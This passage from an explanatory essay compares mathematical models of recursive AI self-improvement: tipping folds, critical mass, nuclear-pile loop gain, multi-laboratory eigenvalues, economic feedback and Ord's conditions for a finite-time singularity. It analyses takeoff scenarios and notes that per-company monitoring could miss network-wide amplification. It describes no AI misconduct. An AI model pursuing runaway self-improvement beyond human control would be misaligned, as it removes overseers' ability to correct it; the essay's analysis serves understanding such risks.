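A push that keeps rising shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. In one of the preprint's cases, with h = 0, the lower valley disappears at about time 270, but capability keeps creeping for a while before it takes off. For a ball that has been following the valley floor, the time from the fold to the singularity is 2.34 divided by the cube root of the product of α and the speed at which the push rises. With the preprint's numbers, that is about 44 time units. Because of the cube root, a push that rises eight times as fast only halves the delay.

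The model can't predict the size of a jump in AI capability. The jump in the example is twentyfold because I chose h = 0.1, which set the ceiling at 10, and a smaller h would have made the jump larger. The equation also has no term for switching the computers off, which is one obvious way to reverse a rise in AI capability.

### Critical mass

The hilltop matters even if the push never changes, because it is a *critical mass*, the level below which self-improvement dies out and above which it takes off. In the first row of the table, a system that starts at 0.9 sinks back to zero, while one that starts at 1.1 climbs to 10 without help.

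The idea is older than Good's paper. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), the mathematician John von Neumann began thinking in the late 1940s about machines that build other machines. He was puzzled that a factory makes things simpler than itself, while living creatures have evolved into more complicated ones. He proposed a "critical size" below which each machine makes something less complex than itself, and above which the process can become "explosive".

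Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a more exact version. Let G be some ability of a system, such as skill at programming, and let G′ be the highest value of G in any system it could build. The process can start only if G′ is greater than G. For it to continue, G′ must also rise at least in proportion to G. Under these conditions, if the first machine is 10 per cent better than its maker, every later machine is at least 10 per cent better than the one before, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain.

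The critical mass in this version is the point where G′ equals G. Suppose that a builder with skill G can make a machine with skill G²/100. A builder at 100 then makes a machine at 100, which makes another at 100. A builder at 90 makes a machine at 81, which makes one at 66, which makes one at 43. A builder at 110 makes a machine at 121, and the next two machines are at 146 and 214. Chalmers calls the possibility that humans are below this point "failure of takeoff". He thinks this unlikely, since people seem to have ways to build systems that program better than they do.

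This argument doesn't require the threshold to be at human level. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises, considers it anthropocentric to assume that the threshold is near human intelligence. Chalmers allows that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human intelligence, as long as it was good at improving itself. In the cubic model, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.49 as the outside push grows, so a laboratory with more computing power could take off with weaker AI. Burtsev likewise puts the transition at a boundary of stability rather than at any particular level of intelligence.

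Other well-known accounts of a threshold turn out to contain no tipping point when written as equations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "crossover", after which, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to his book, much of the work of improving the AI comes from the AI itself. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improvement by the AI's resistance to being improved, which he calls recalcitrance. In the simplest case, people contribute a constant effort O, the AI contributes effort equal to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance R is constant:

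İ = (O + I)/R

The crossover comes when I equals O. Progress is then twice as fast as when the AI contributed nothing, and it reached that speed smoothly. The equation has no stable or unstable equilibrium at any positive I, so the crossover only marks where the AI's share of the effort passes one half.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) sets out Bostrom's argument and adds a case he doesn't mention, in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence. If the rise is linear, the speed of improvement approaches a constant from below and there is no explosion. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't settle whether recalcitrance does rise, but it shows how much Bostrom's conclusion depends on his assumption about recalcitrance.

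### The nuclear pile

The most famous comparison, made in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court. The pile's equivalent of loop gain is k, the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. On 2 December 1942, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the last one, with k at only 1.0006, the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

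The pile seems to behave like a fold but has a different mathematical form. If one fresh neutron enters the pile in each round, the count settles at 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k = 0.9, 100 when k = 0.99 and 1,000 when k = 0.999. The resting state moves off to infinity as k approaches 1, rather than merging with a hilltop, so the count rises hugely before the threshold. In the cubic model, by contrast, capability is still at 0.49 when the valley disappears. The pile also has no hysteresis, since putting the rod back stops the reaction. If AI progress resembles a pile, people would probably see the threshold approaching and could still reverse course after crossing it, whereas with a fold they might not be able to do either.

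In a pile, the bricks and rods determine k, so adding neutrons while k is below 1 never makes the pile self-sustaining. In models of AI, by contrast, capability often both grows and determines how well the self-improvement loop works, which is why it makes sense to speak of a critical level of capability. Yudkowsky conceded in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) that self-improvement isn't directly analogous to a uranium heap, because neutrons repeat the same step but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

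People sometimes take the history of the atomic bomb as further support. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Five years earlier, nobody had made one even twice as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this jump is separate from critical mass. Explosives improved abruptly because physicists switched from chemical to nuclear energy and there was nothing in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI, so the analogy with a pile doesn't make a sudden advance in AI technology much more likely.

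### A threshold of introspection

Zhang and colleagues propose a candidate for von Neumann's critical size in today's AI. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it is capable of *introspection*. They use the term for the ability to simulate one's own operation well enough to find faults and choose changes, and it does not imply consciousness. Errors would accumulate and progress would stall in a system below this threshold, while each round of changes could produce a real gain in a system above it.

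The argument begins with von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, in which a constructor builds whatever a tape describes, a copier duplicates the tape, and a controller runs the two in order. If the tape describes the whole machine, the result is a second machine with its own tape. Software can do something similar, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that it is always possible to write a program with access to its own source code. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified successor, which then does the same.

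Conversely, they also prove that a self-contained program that can deliberately change any part of itself must contain a description of its whole working body and a way to read that description. Current language models don't appear to meet this condition. They have some knowledge of their own abilities, but there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights, the billions of numbers that determine what they do.

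I don't think this shows that compounding improvement can't begin without introspection. The theorem is about the power to make changes, and Zhang and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee better performance. It also covers only self-contained programs, while an AI laboratory includes training code, test suites, computers and people. An AI agent that finds a better training method can improve its successor without simulating itself, just as human researchers have improved AI for decades without understanding their own brains. The training code already does part of the job of von Neumann's tape. At most, introspection is a threshold for a system that has to improve entirely by itself.

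### Is there a valley to leave?

The cubic model has an advantage over the growth laws because its resting states don't depend on the scale used to measure capability. A system that stands still on one scale stands still on all of them, so a fold would appear on every scale too. Growth exponents do change with the scale, and AI capability has no known natural unit. Chalmers notes a similar problem with arguments for an explosion, which may succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

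But this view needs evidence that AI has resting states. The preprint doesn't derive its equation from what engineers know about AI. Its X originally stood for temperature in a climate model, where the term −aX makes sense because a warmer planet radiates more heat and cools down again. AI has no obvious equivalent. In the model, if the push drops back to zero before the fold, capability also falls to zero, but a laboratory that lost its funding would still have its algorithms.

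AI capability has also kept rising. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, describes progress as rapid but largely continuous, with no break or acceleration that would suggest autonomous self-improvement. The claim about acceleration is out of date, given the recent speed-up that METR estimates. Still, faster growth is very different from a system resting in one stable state and then tipping into another.

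A defender of the fold can answer that a system in a moving valley would also grow steadily. In the worked example, the growing push moves the valley, and capability rises from 0 to 0.49 before anything tips. Investment and computing power have grown enormously, so perhaps they have raised capability in the same way. In that case, progress would stop if those inputs stopped growing. Under the research law, progress with a fixed workforce would slow down but never stop.

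Another possible defence is to look for the valley in the *speed* of progress. Let g be the percentage growth rate of the technology level A, and suppose that AI does all the research while computing power grows at a constant rate n. If β is larger than λ, then under the research law g tends towards a stable value of λn/(β − λ), and any disturbance to it fades. With λ = 0.6, this value is 3n when β = 0.8 and 12n when β = 0.65. As β falls towards λ, it goes to infinity, as the neutron count does in the pile. The standard model of AI research therefore has the same kind of threshold as the pile, but no fold. To get a fold, a modeller would have to add a feedback that is weak at low speeds and strong at high ones.

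The case for a fold is strongest in a narrower setting, where an AI system tries to improve itself while all outside inputs stay fixed. Some evidence suggests that such a system has a resting state. In experiments reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, language models that criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. Without an outside check, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, depends on tests that people designed.

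A closed loop can also lower capability, which would justify the −aX term. When developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones, errors accumulate and the data become less varied, an effect known as *model collapse*. Fresh data and reliable tests would be the outside push that counteracts it. If a system became good enough to check its own work, it might not need this push and could start to improve by itself.

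Ordinary diminishing returns would also make a closed loop level off, so a plateau alone isn't evidence of a fold. Unlike diminishing returns, a fold should make two systems with the same fixed inputs end up far apart if their starting abilities are slightly different and fall on either side of the hilltop. One would stay near its old level and the other would end up much higher. The evidence on self-revision shows systems getting stuck, but it doesn't show a slightly better one going on to improve much further. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their threshold is sharp or gradual. If it is gradual, a closed loop could get steadily better at improving itself without tipping.

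## The view that what matters is whether the loop amplifies itself

A feedback loop can start to behave differently even if AI has no stable state to tip out of. Fermi's nuclear pile did so when each neutron began to produce, on average, slightly more than one successor. Several people who model AI think this is the kind of threshold to look for, so they focus on whether the loop gain is above or below 1.

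### Just below one and just above it

Suppose each event in a chain causes k events in the next round, and one new event arrives from outside every round. The tenth round has 9.6 events if k = 0.99 and 10.5 if k = 1.01, so the two chains would be hard to tell apart with noisy instruments. By the thousandth round, the chain with k = 0.99 has levelled off at 100 events per round, while the one with k = 1.01 has reached 2.1 million.

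The length of a round also matters, as Yudkowsky shows with the Chicago pile. Most neutrons in a pile leave an atom as it splits, but about 0.6 per cent appear later, when fragments of the atom break down. The pile's k was 1.0006 with these delayed neutrons and 0.9946 without them. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived, so it took two minutes to double. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

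At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,156 rounds, so the average round lasted about a tenth of a second in the real pile and would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second in the prompt one. Raising k by another 0.6 per cent would have made the growth more than a thousand times faster. In a loop with a slow route and a fast route, the violent change can therefore come some way after k passes 1, when the fast route can sustain the loop without the slow one.

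AI research also has a fast route, through software, and a slow one, through new chips. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories. If AI progress needs the slow route to amplify itself, it will accelerate only as fast as those factories can be built.

He sketches three cases. In the "fizzle", k is well below 1 because returns to thinking are logarithmic. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gains 6.908 units. If it reinvests those, the gain becomes 6.915 and hardly changes after that. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it arguably has been for the world economy over many decades, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In the "explosion", k is far above 1 on prompt returns alone, as in a nuclear bomb, where it is about 2.3.

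Yudkowsky says that he isn't arguing by analogy, and the pile wouldn't support such an argument. Fermi could calculate k because physicists understood neutrons and uranium, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much better an AI gets when a slightly better AI works on it. The pile helps identify what to ask about a feedback loop, but going further requires breaking k down into things that a laboratory could measure.

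### What goes into the loop gain

Burtsev attempts this. His variable x measures how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks. The scale is logarithmic, so x rises by 0.69 whenever the cost halves. Four other quantities determine how x grows:

- The *recursive gain*, a, is how strongly a rise in x would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives the development pipeline and reaches the next generation of AI.
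- σ (sigma) is the *hardening* of research, or how quickly productivity falls as x rises and the easy improvements run out.
- τ (tau) is the generation time, the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research.

When a, χ and σ are constant, the growth equation is

ẋ(t) = u × exp[χa x(t − τ) − σ x(t)]

where u is the baseline pace of research and exp[…] means e to the power of the bracket. The positive term contains capability as it was a time τ ago, because researchers work with AI that somebody finished building a while back. The negative term contains capability as it is now, because the difficulty of the remaining problems depends on how far the field has already got.

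Without a delay, this is the research law for full automation, where x is the logarithm of A, χa replaces λ and σ replaces β. Burtsev's version adds the delay and lets people stay in the loop.

The share χ is easy to confuse with autonomy, but it can be high in a laboratory where people promptly check and adopt the AI's work, and low in a fully autonomous system whose results fail evaluation or never make it into the next model. χ can also fall as AI produces more, for instance if the same few reviewers have to read ten times as much code.

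Suppose a is 2 and σ is 1. If 40 per cent of the gain survives the pipeline, an improvement of 1 leads to 0.8 of further improvement, net of growing difficulty. If 60 per cent survives, the same improvement leads to 1.2. So a company could start a self-amplifying process by clearing its review queue, without making its AI more intelligent.

### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

Imagine two identical laboratories, and give one of them a clever trick that puts it slightly ahead. Call the lead ξ (xi). After a delay, the better AI speeds up the leader's research by a fraction χaξ. But the leader has also reached the harder problems sooner, which slows it down by a fraction σξ. If both laboratories were progressing at speed v, the lead changes at the rate

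ξ̇(t) = vχa ξ(t − τ) − vσ ξ(t)

To solve this, suppose that the lead grows at a constant rate γ (gamma), so that ξ = e^(γt). One delay ago, the lead was smaller by a factor of e^(−γτ). Substituting this in and dividing by e^(γt) gives the *characteristic equation*:

γ + vσ = vχa e^(−γτ)

As γ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they are equal at exactly one real value of γ. At γ = 0 the left side is vσ and the right side is vχa. If χa is larger than σ, the two sides therefore meet at a positive γ and the lead grows. If χa is smaller, they meet at a negative γ and the lead fades. (There are also complex solutions, which describe oscillations, but these always grow more slowly or fade faster than the real one.) The condition for a growing lead is that

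R = χa/σ

exceeds 1. R is Burtsev's reproduction number, which is the loop gain.

The threshold doesn't depend on the speed v. More money, chips and staff make research faster, but they increase the help from better AI and the drag from harder problems in the same proportion. In this model, a laboratory can't cross the threshold by spending more unless the spending also improves a, χ or σ. In the cubic model of tipping, by contrast, a stronger outside push lowers the critical level of capability.

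Nothing jumps when R reaches 1. Close to the threshold, the solution is approximately

γ ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

which passes smoothly through zero. Take vσ = 1 a year and a delay of half a year. At R = 0.95, a lead shrinks by about 3 per cent a year, and at R = 1.05 it grows by about 3 per cent a year, which means that it takes 21 years to double.

Further above the threshold, the delay becomes the main constraint. The table gives γ for R = 1.5 at three values of vσ, which is proportional to the speed of research.

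| vσ, per year | Growth rate of a lead with no delay | Growth rate with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.80 |

To see where the right-hand column is heading, divide the characteristic equation by vσ. The left side becomes 1 + γ/(vσ), and when research is very fast the second term is negligible. What remains is 1 = R e^(−γτ), so

γ = ln R / τ

For R = 1.5 and a half-year delay, this is 0.81 a year. Each trip round the loop multiplies the lead by at most 1.5, and there are only two trips a year, so the lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers there are.

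Chan and colleagues use the exponents λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The same calculation with these values and no delay gives a small lead that at first grows at a rate of 0.72 a year, at which it would double in about a year. With a half-year delay, the initial rate is 0.33 a year, and doubling would take a little over two years. R is 1.39 in both cases, so the loop still amplifies itself with the delay.

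The cap is less reassuring if the delay can shrink. Burtsev chose half a year as a plausible figure, not a measured one. If automation cut the cycle to a month, the loop would run twelve times a year, and an R of 1.5 would allow a 130-fold increase in that time. Anyone who relies on the delay to prevent a rapid explosion has to argue that training, testing and deploying a new system will stay slow even when AI does most of the work.

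### From AGI to ASI in 72 years or in six months

Hardening can't stay constant forever if methods have a limit. Burtsev sets today's capability at x = 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at x = 1, and assumes that the productivity of research, before any help from AI, falls as (1 − x)². The hardening is then

σ = 2/(1 − x)

which is 2 today, 4 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.8, and goes to infinity at the limit. Since the gain χa is finite, the loop gain has to fall below 1 somewhere before the limit. This is where the runway ends in the model.

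He then places two thresholds on the scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), at 0.5, means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), at 0.8, means much better performance on the same tasks. He sets the baseline pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, close to the median answer from a recent panel of experts. The surviving share χ starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI improves, and the delay is half a year. Only the recursive gain differs between the scenarios.

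| Recursive gain, a | Highest loop gain, R | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev says that no direct measurements constrain the gain, the surviving share or the hardening, and that he chose values to show different kinds of behaviour. The 72-year gap between AGI and ASI also depends on his assumptions. With no feedback, the time to reach a capability of x is 24x/(1 − x) years, which gives 24 years for AGI and 96 for ASI. If the ASI threshold were 0.7 instead, the gap would shrink to 32 years, still with no feedback.

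Stronger feedback brings AGI forward by up to 20 years but ASI by up to 91, because its effect accumulates. This difference is more informative than the dates themselves. It means that people who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive could still disagree widely about how long ASI will take after that.

The gap in the table shortens because of the strength of the feedback over the whole climb, not because R passes 1. At a gain of 3, the loop gain R never exceeds 1.06, yet the gap falls from 72 years to under 12. Solving the same equations with a gain of 2.8, for which R peaks at 0.99, gives a gap of about 13 years. Crossing the threshold therefore has no visible effect on the timetable, and a loop that isn't quite self-amplifying can still produce most of the acceleration.

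In the fastest scenario, the climb from AGI to ASI takes 0.45 years, which is less than the half-year delay before AI feeds back into research. AI that has passed the AGI threshold can't contribute before ASI arrives, so all the AI help during the climb comes from systems built before AGI. This differs from the usual story, in which AGI is invented and then builds its successor.

Amplification eventually ends in every scenario where it occurs. With a gain of 3, the loop gain drops back below 1 at x = 0.30, well short of AGI. With a gain of 6, this happens at x = 0.67, between the AGI and ASI thresholds, and with a gain of 15, at x = 0.87, after ASI has arrived. Progress continues from there, but a new lead fades instead of growing.

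A scientific breakthrough could start the process again by raising the limit. Suppose capability has reached 0.8 with a gain of 3, so the loop gain is down to 0.3. If somebody finds a new paradigm with a limit of 1.5, the hardening falls from 10 to 2.9 and the loop gain jumps to 1.05. Burtsev therefore expects that AI could go through several surges, each lasting until researchers exhaust the current paradigm. It then matters a great deal whether AI can find new paradigms as well as exhaust old ones, and his model makes no assumption about this.

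### Adding up the loops

Economists have reached nearly the same threshold by a different route. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states the threshold in terms of *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If 1 per cent more fertiliser produces 0.3 per cent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

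The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. The simplest model of AI research has two loops. In one, existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find new ones. With β = 0.8 in the research law, this loop has a strength of 1 − β, or 0.2. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which then find better algorithms. If 1 per cent better algorithms make models 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable models find improvements 1.2 per cent faster, this loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

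Progress accelerates by itself if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 0.8, so if outside inputs such as staff and computing power stay the same, the percentage growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If more capable models instead found improvements 2 per cent faster, the loop through AI would have a strength of 1.0 and the total would be 1.2, so the growth rate would rise.

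This total is the growth exponent p, generalised to research that people and AI do together. Dividing the strength of the loop through AI by the shortfall it has to make up gives Burtsev's ratio, which is 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75 in the weaker case and 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 in the stronger one. Burtsev notes that the two groups derived their conditions independently. Their agreement is a check on the algebra, but it is not evidence about the value of the loop gain in a real laboratory.

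A big practical advantage of the elasticity version is that the unit of capability cancels out. Suppose someone replaces a capability score with its square. Each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms now raises the score by twice as many per cent, but each per cent of the score speeds up research half as much, so the product of the two effects stays the same. We can therefore check whether the loop amplifies itself without deciding what the natural scale of intelligence is. We do need to know how much faster research goes when the models improve, and a very rough estimate in the paper suggests that it doesn't yet speed up enough for the loop to amplify itself.

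The paper calls a total above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration", which means only that growth is speeding up at the current level of technology. If the elasticities later fall, the result may be only a temporary growth spurt. The paper reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

The loop also needs only the abilities that are useful for AI research. AI might keep improving at optimising training code, where a computer can check the result in minutes, without improving much at work that is hard to check. The paper calls this a *narrow* acceleration. The condition for it contains no term for the broad abilities that most of the economy depends on, so algorithmic progress could accelerate for some time with little effect on the economy.

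### Two laboratories

The discussion so far has considered one loop in one organisation. But laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models, so an improvement at one laboratory can raise research productivity at another, which can lead to further improvement at the first.

Suppose that two laboratories each have a loop gain of 0.7 on their own, so that an improvement in either of them dies away. Now suppose that each improvement also produces 0.5 of further improvement in the other laboratory. The numbers can go in a *matrix*, with one row for each laboratory that receives the benefit and one column for each that provides it:

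| | From laboratory 1 | From laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To laboratory 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| To laboratory 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Start with an improvement of 1 in laboratory 1 alone.

| Round | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.73 |

The total grows by 20 per cent a round, although neither laboratory could sustain growth alone. An equal mix of improvements keeps its proportions and grows by a factor of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 each round. Such a factor is called an *eigenvalue* of the matrix, and 1.2 is the largest one here. Burtsev shows that, in general, the network amplifies improvements when the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, even if every laboratory's own gain is below 1.

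This is a problem for monitoring the process company by company. An auditor would measure 0.7 for the internal loop at both laboratories and could conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

However, help raises the largest eigenvalue only if it flows in both directions. If laboratory 1 publishes everything and laboratory 2 publishes nothing, the eigenvalue stays at 0.7 no matter how much laboratory 2 learns, because none of it gets back to laboratory 1. In general, the eigenvalue is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two cross gains. Cross gains of 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly 1.0, whereas cross gains of 0.5 and 0.5, which have the same sum, give 1.2.

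The matrix has a second eigenvalue, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is the factor by which the gap between the laboratories changes each round. In the table, laboratory 1 starts 1 unit ahead, and its lead shrinks to 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008. The sharing that makes the pair self-amplifying also shrinks any lead one laboratory has over the other. Two secretive laboratories with an internal gain of 1.15 and a cross gain of 0.05 also have a largest eigenvalue of 1.2, but the gap between them grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. Both pairs accelerate equally fast, but only in the secretive pair could one laboratory end up far ahead.

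Yudkowsky emphasized this distinction, though without the matrix. He asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. But human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because useful mutations in one species never reached the other.

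He described two extremes for AI. In a local takeoff, a few secretive projects have designs too different for them to share improvements, and the leader's small head start becomes unbeatable. In a global takeoff, many similar AIs trade improvements, and none could take off without the rest. He leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected the returns to be so large that even a week's lead would be decisive, but he conceded that designs might converge, which would make sharing easier.

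Burtsev simulated three kinds of network, all starting from the scenario with a gain of 3.

| Network | Research effort | Delay, years | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little sharing | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem, strong sharing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs, some sharing | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem has the shortest gap between AGI and ASI, even though it makes the least effort and every laboratory in it has an internal gain below 1. The rival blocs make the most effort and reach AGI first, but then take longer to reach ASI. Burtsev chose the sharing, effort and delay separately for each network, so the ranking reflects his choices and doesn't show that openness is more dangerous than secrecy. In the simulations, total effort is still a poor guide to how close a network is to amplifying itself.

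### When the economy joins the loop

Companies sell AI and spend the proceeds on chips. This is also a feedback loop, and it can push the total past 1 when research alone would not.

In the earlier example, the loop through AI supplies only 0.75 of the feedback needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Suppose that 1 per cent more capable models bring in 0.3 per cent more revenue, and that the company's stocks of chips grow in proportion to revenue. If 1 per cent more training chips make the models 0.5 per cent more capable, this route adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The company also buys chips that run experiments and AI researchers. If 1 per cent more of these chips speed up the discovery of algorithms by 0.6 per cent, that route adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5/0.8, or about 0.11. The total is now 1.01, which is enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

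This acceleration depends on the slow route to make up the shortfall in the fast one, as the chain reaction in the Chicago pile did, so it can't proceed much faster than people can build data centres.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a whole economy. Its model has several research sectors, including software and hardware. In the technological loop, progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes "explosive", which here means super-exponential, when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. The test is again whether the largest eigenvalue of a feedback matrix exceeds 1, with sectors in place of laboratories.

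Automation strengthens the loops because it replaces labour with something that investment can increase. An economy can't produce more scientists just by investing more in machines, but if AI does part of the scientists' work, more computers mean more science. According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, whether growth is explosive depends only on labour's share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the fraction of tasks in each sector that AI performs.

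If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, past estimates of diminishing returns put the threshold at only 13 per cent. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

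Growth picks up well before the threshold. At 8 per cent automation, the economy's steady growth rate has already doubled. As with the pile, there should therefore be some warning before the threshold, as long as automation advances slowly enough for growth to settle at each new level.

The 13 per cent figure should be treated with caution, because the calculation assumes that the tasks left to humans never delay the others. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, although they also find that sufficiently fast automation can offset them. The estimates of diminishing returns may also not apply to research by AI, because they come from human research.

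Davidson and colleagues say that when the loops are only just strong enough, output may still take many decades to diverge to infinity. But in their simple simulation, which they calibrated to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation everywhere else produce a singularity within six years.

The power law for a single quantity illustrates how both can be true. The time to the singularity is 1/((p − 1)g), where p is the growth exponent and g is the starting growth rate. With an exponent of 1.15, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year reaches the singularity in 222 years. Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year, as Davidson and colleagues suggest it roughly has since 2012, reaches it in six years. The loops are equally strong, but efficiency starts out growing 37 times as fast.

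## The view that growth would be fast but never singular

Except for Burtsev's equation, which includes a delay, the growth laws described so far assume that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone must first train the better model, manufacture the better chip or install the better software. Ord argues that this delay changes which kinds of explosion are possible, because a quantity that grows in rounds can become infinite only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero.

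He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes the volume well, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

### Infinity needs infinitely many rounds

Let Aₙ be the technology level after n trips round the feedback loop, and let each trip add an amount that depends on the level already reached:

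Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A², continuous growth produces a singularity. If A instead grows in rounds that each add A², then starting from 1 the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and the number of digits roughly doubles each round. If a round takes three months, a decade contains only 40 of them, so A is still finite at the end. A faster-growing f would not change this, since finitely many finite gains always have a finite sum.

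Everything therefore depends on how many rounds fit in before a given date. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

He names the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how infinitely many steps could fit in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. The proof is short. If the generation times sum to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A has passed every finite level by then.

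A process can grow very fast and still fail the Zeno condition. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each one multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. But the total time taken by the rounds grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. A process can also meet the Zeno condition but fail the boundlessness condition. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and A increases by 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, but A rises by only 2 in total.

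Growth can be singular even when each round's gain is tiny, provided the rounds shrink fast enough, but if they shrink too slowly, even enormous gains won't make it singular. In another of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A. If the first round takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 101 years, but after 50 years it has risen by only about 69. Since this process is singular and the one with the 600-digit number is not, "singular" is a poor synonym for "sudden".

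It is also easy to confuse generation time with doubling time. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. There is no singularity, because each round still takes three months, even though the average doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days as if one were approaching. Continuous models can't distinguish generation time from doubling time because they contain no rounds.

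### Computers that design faster computers

Ord retells the clearest example of shrinking rounds, which is forty years old. In his version, computer speeds double every two years until AI takes over the work of improving them. The next doubling still takes 2 years, but after that doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the following one takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. All the doublings from the AI takeover onward take 4 years in total.

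The original is slightly different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a continuous model in which the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Let c be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Then

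ċ = Rx and ẋ/x = 0.173c

In the first equation, money adds scientists, and in the second, scientists make computing cheaper. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community (R = 1), the model reaches infinity in four to five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore increases the time to the singularity less than fivefold. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

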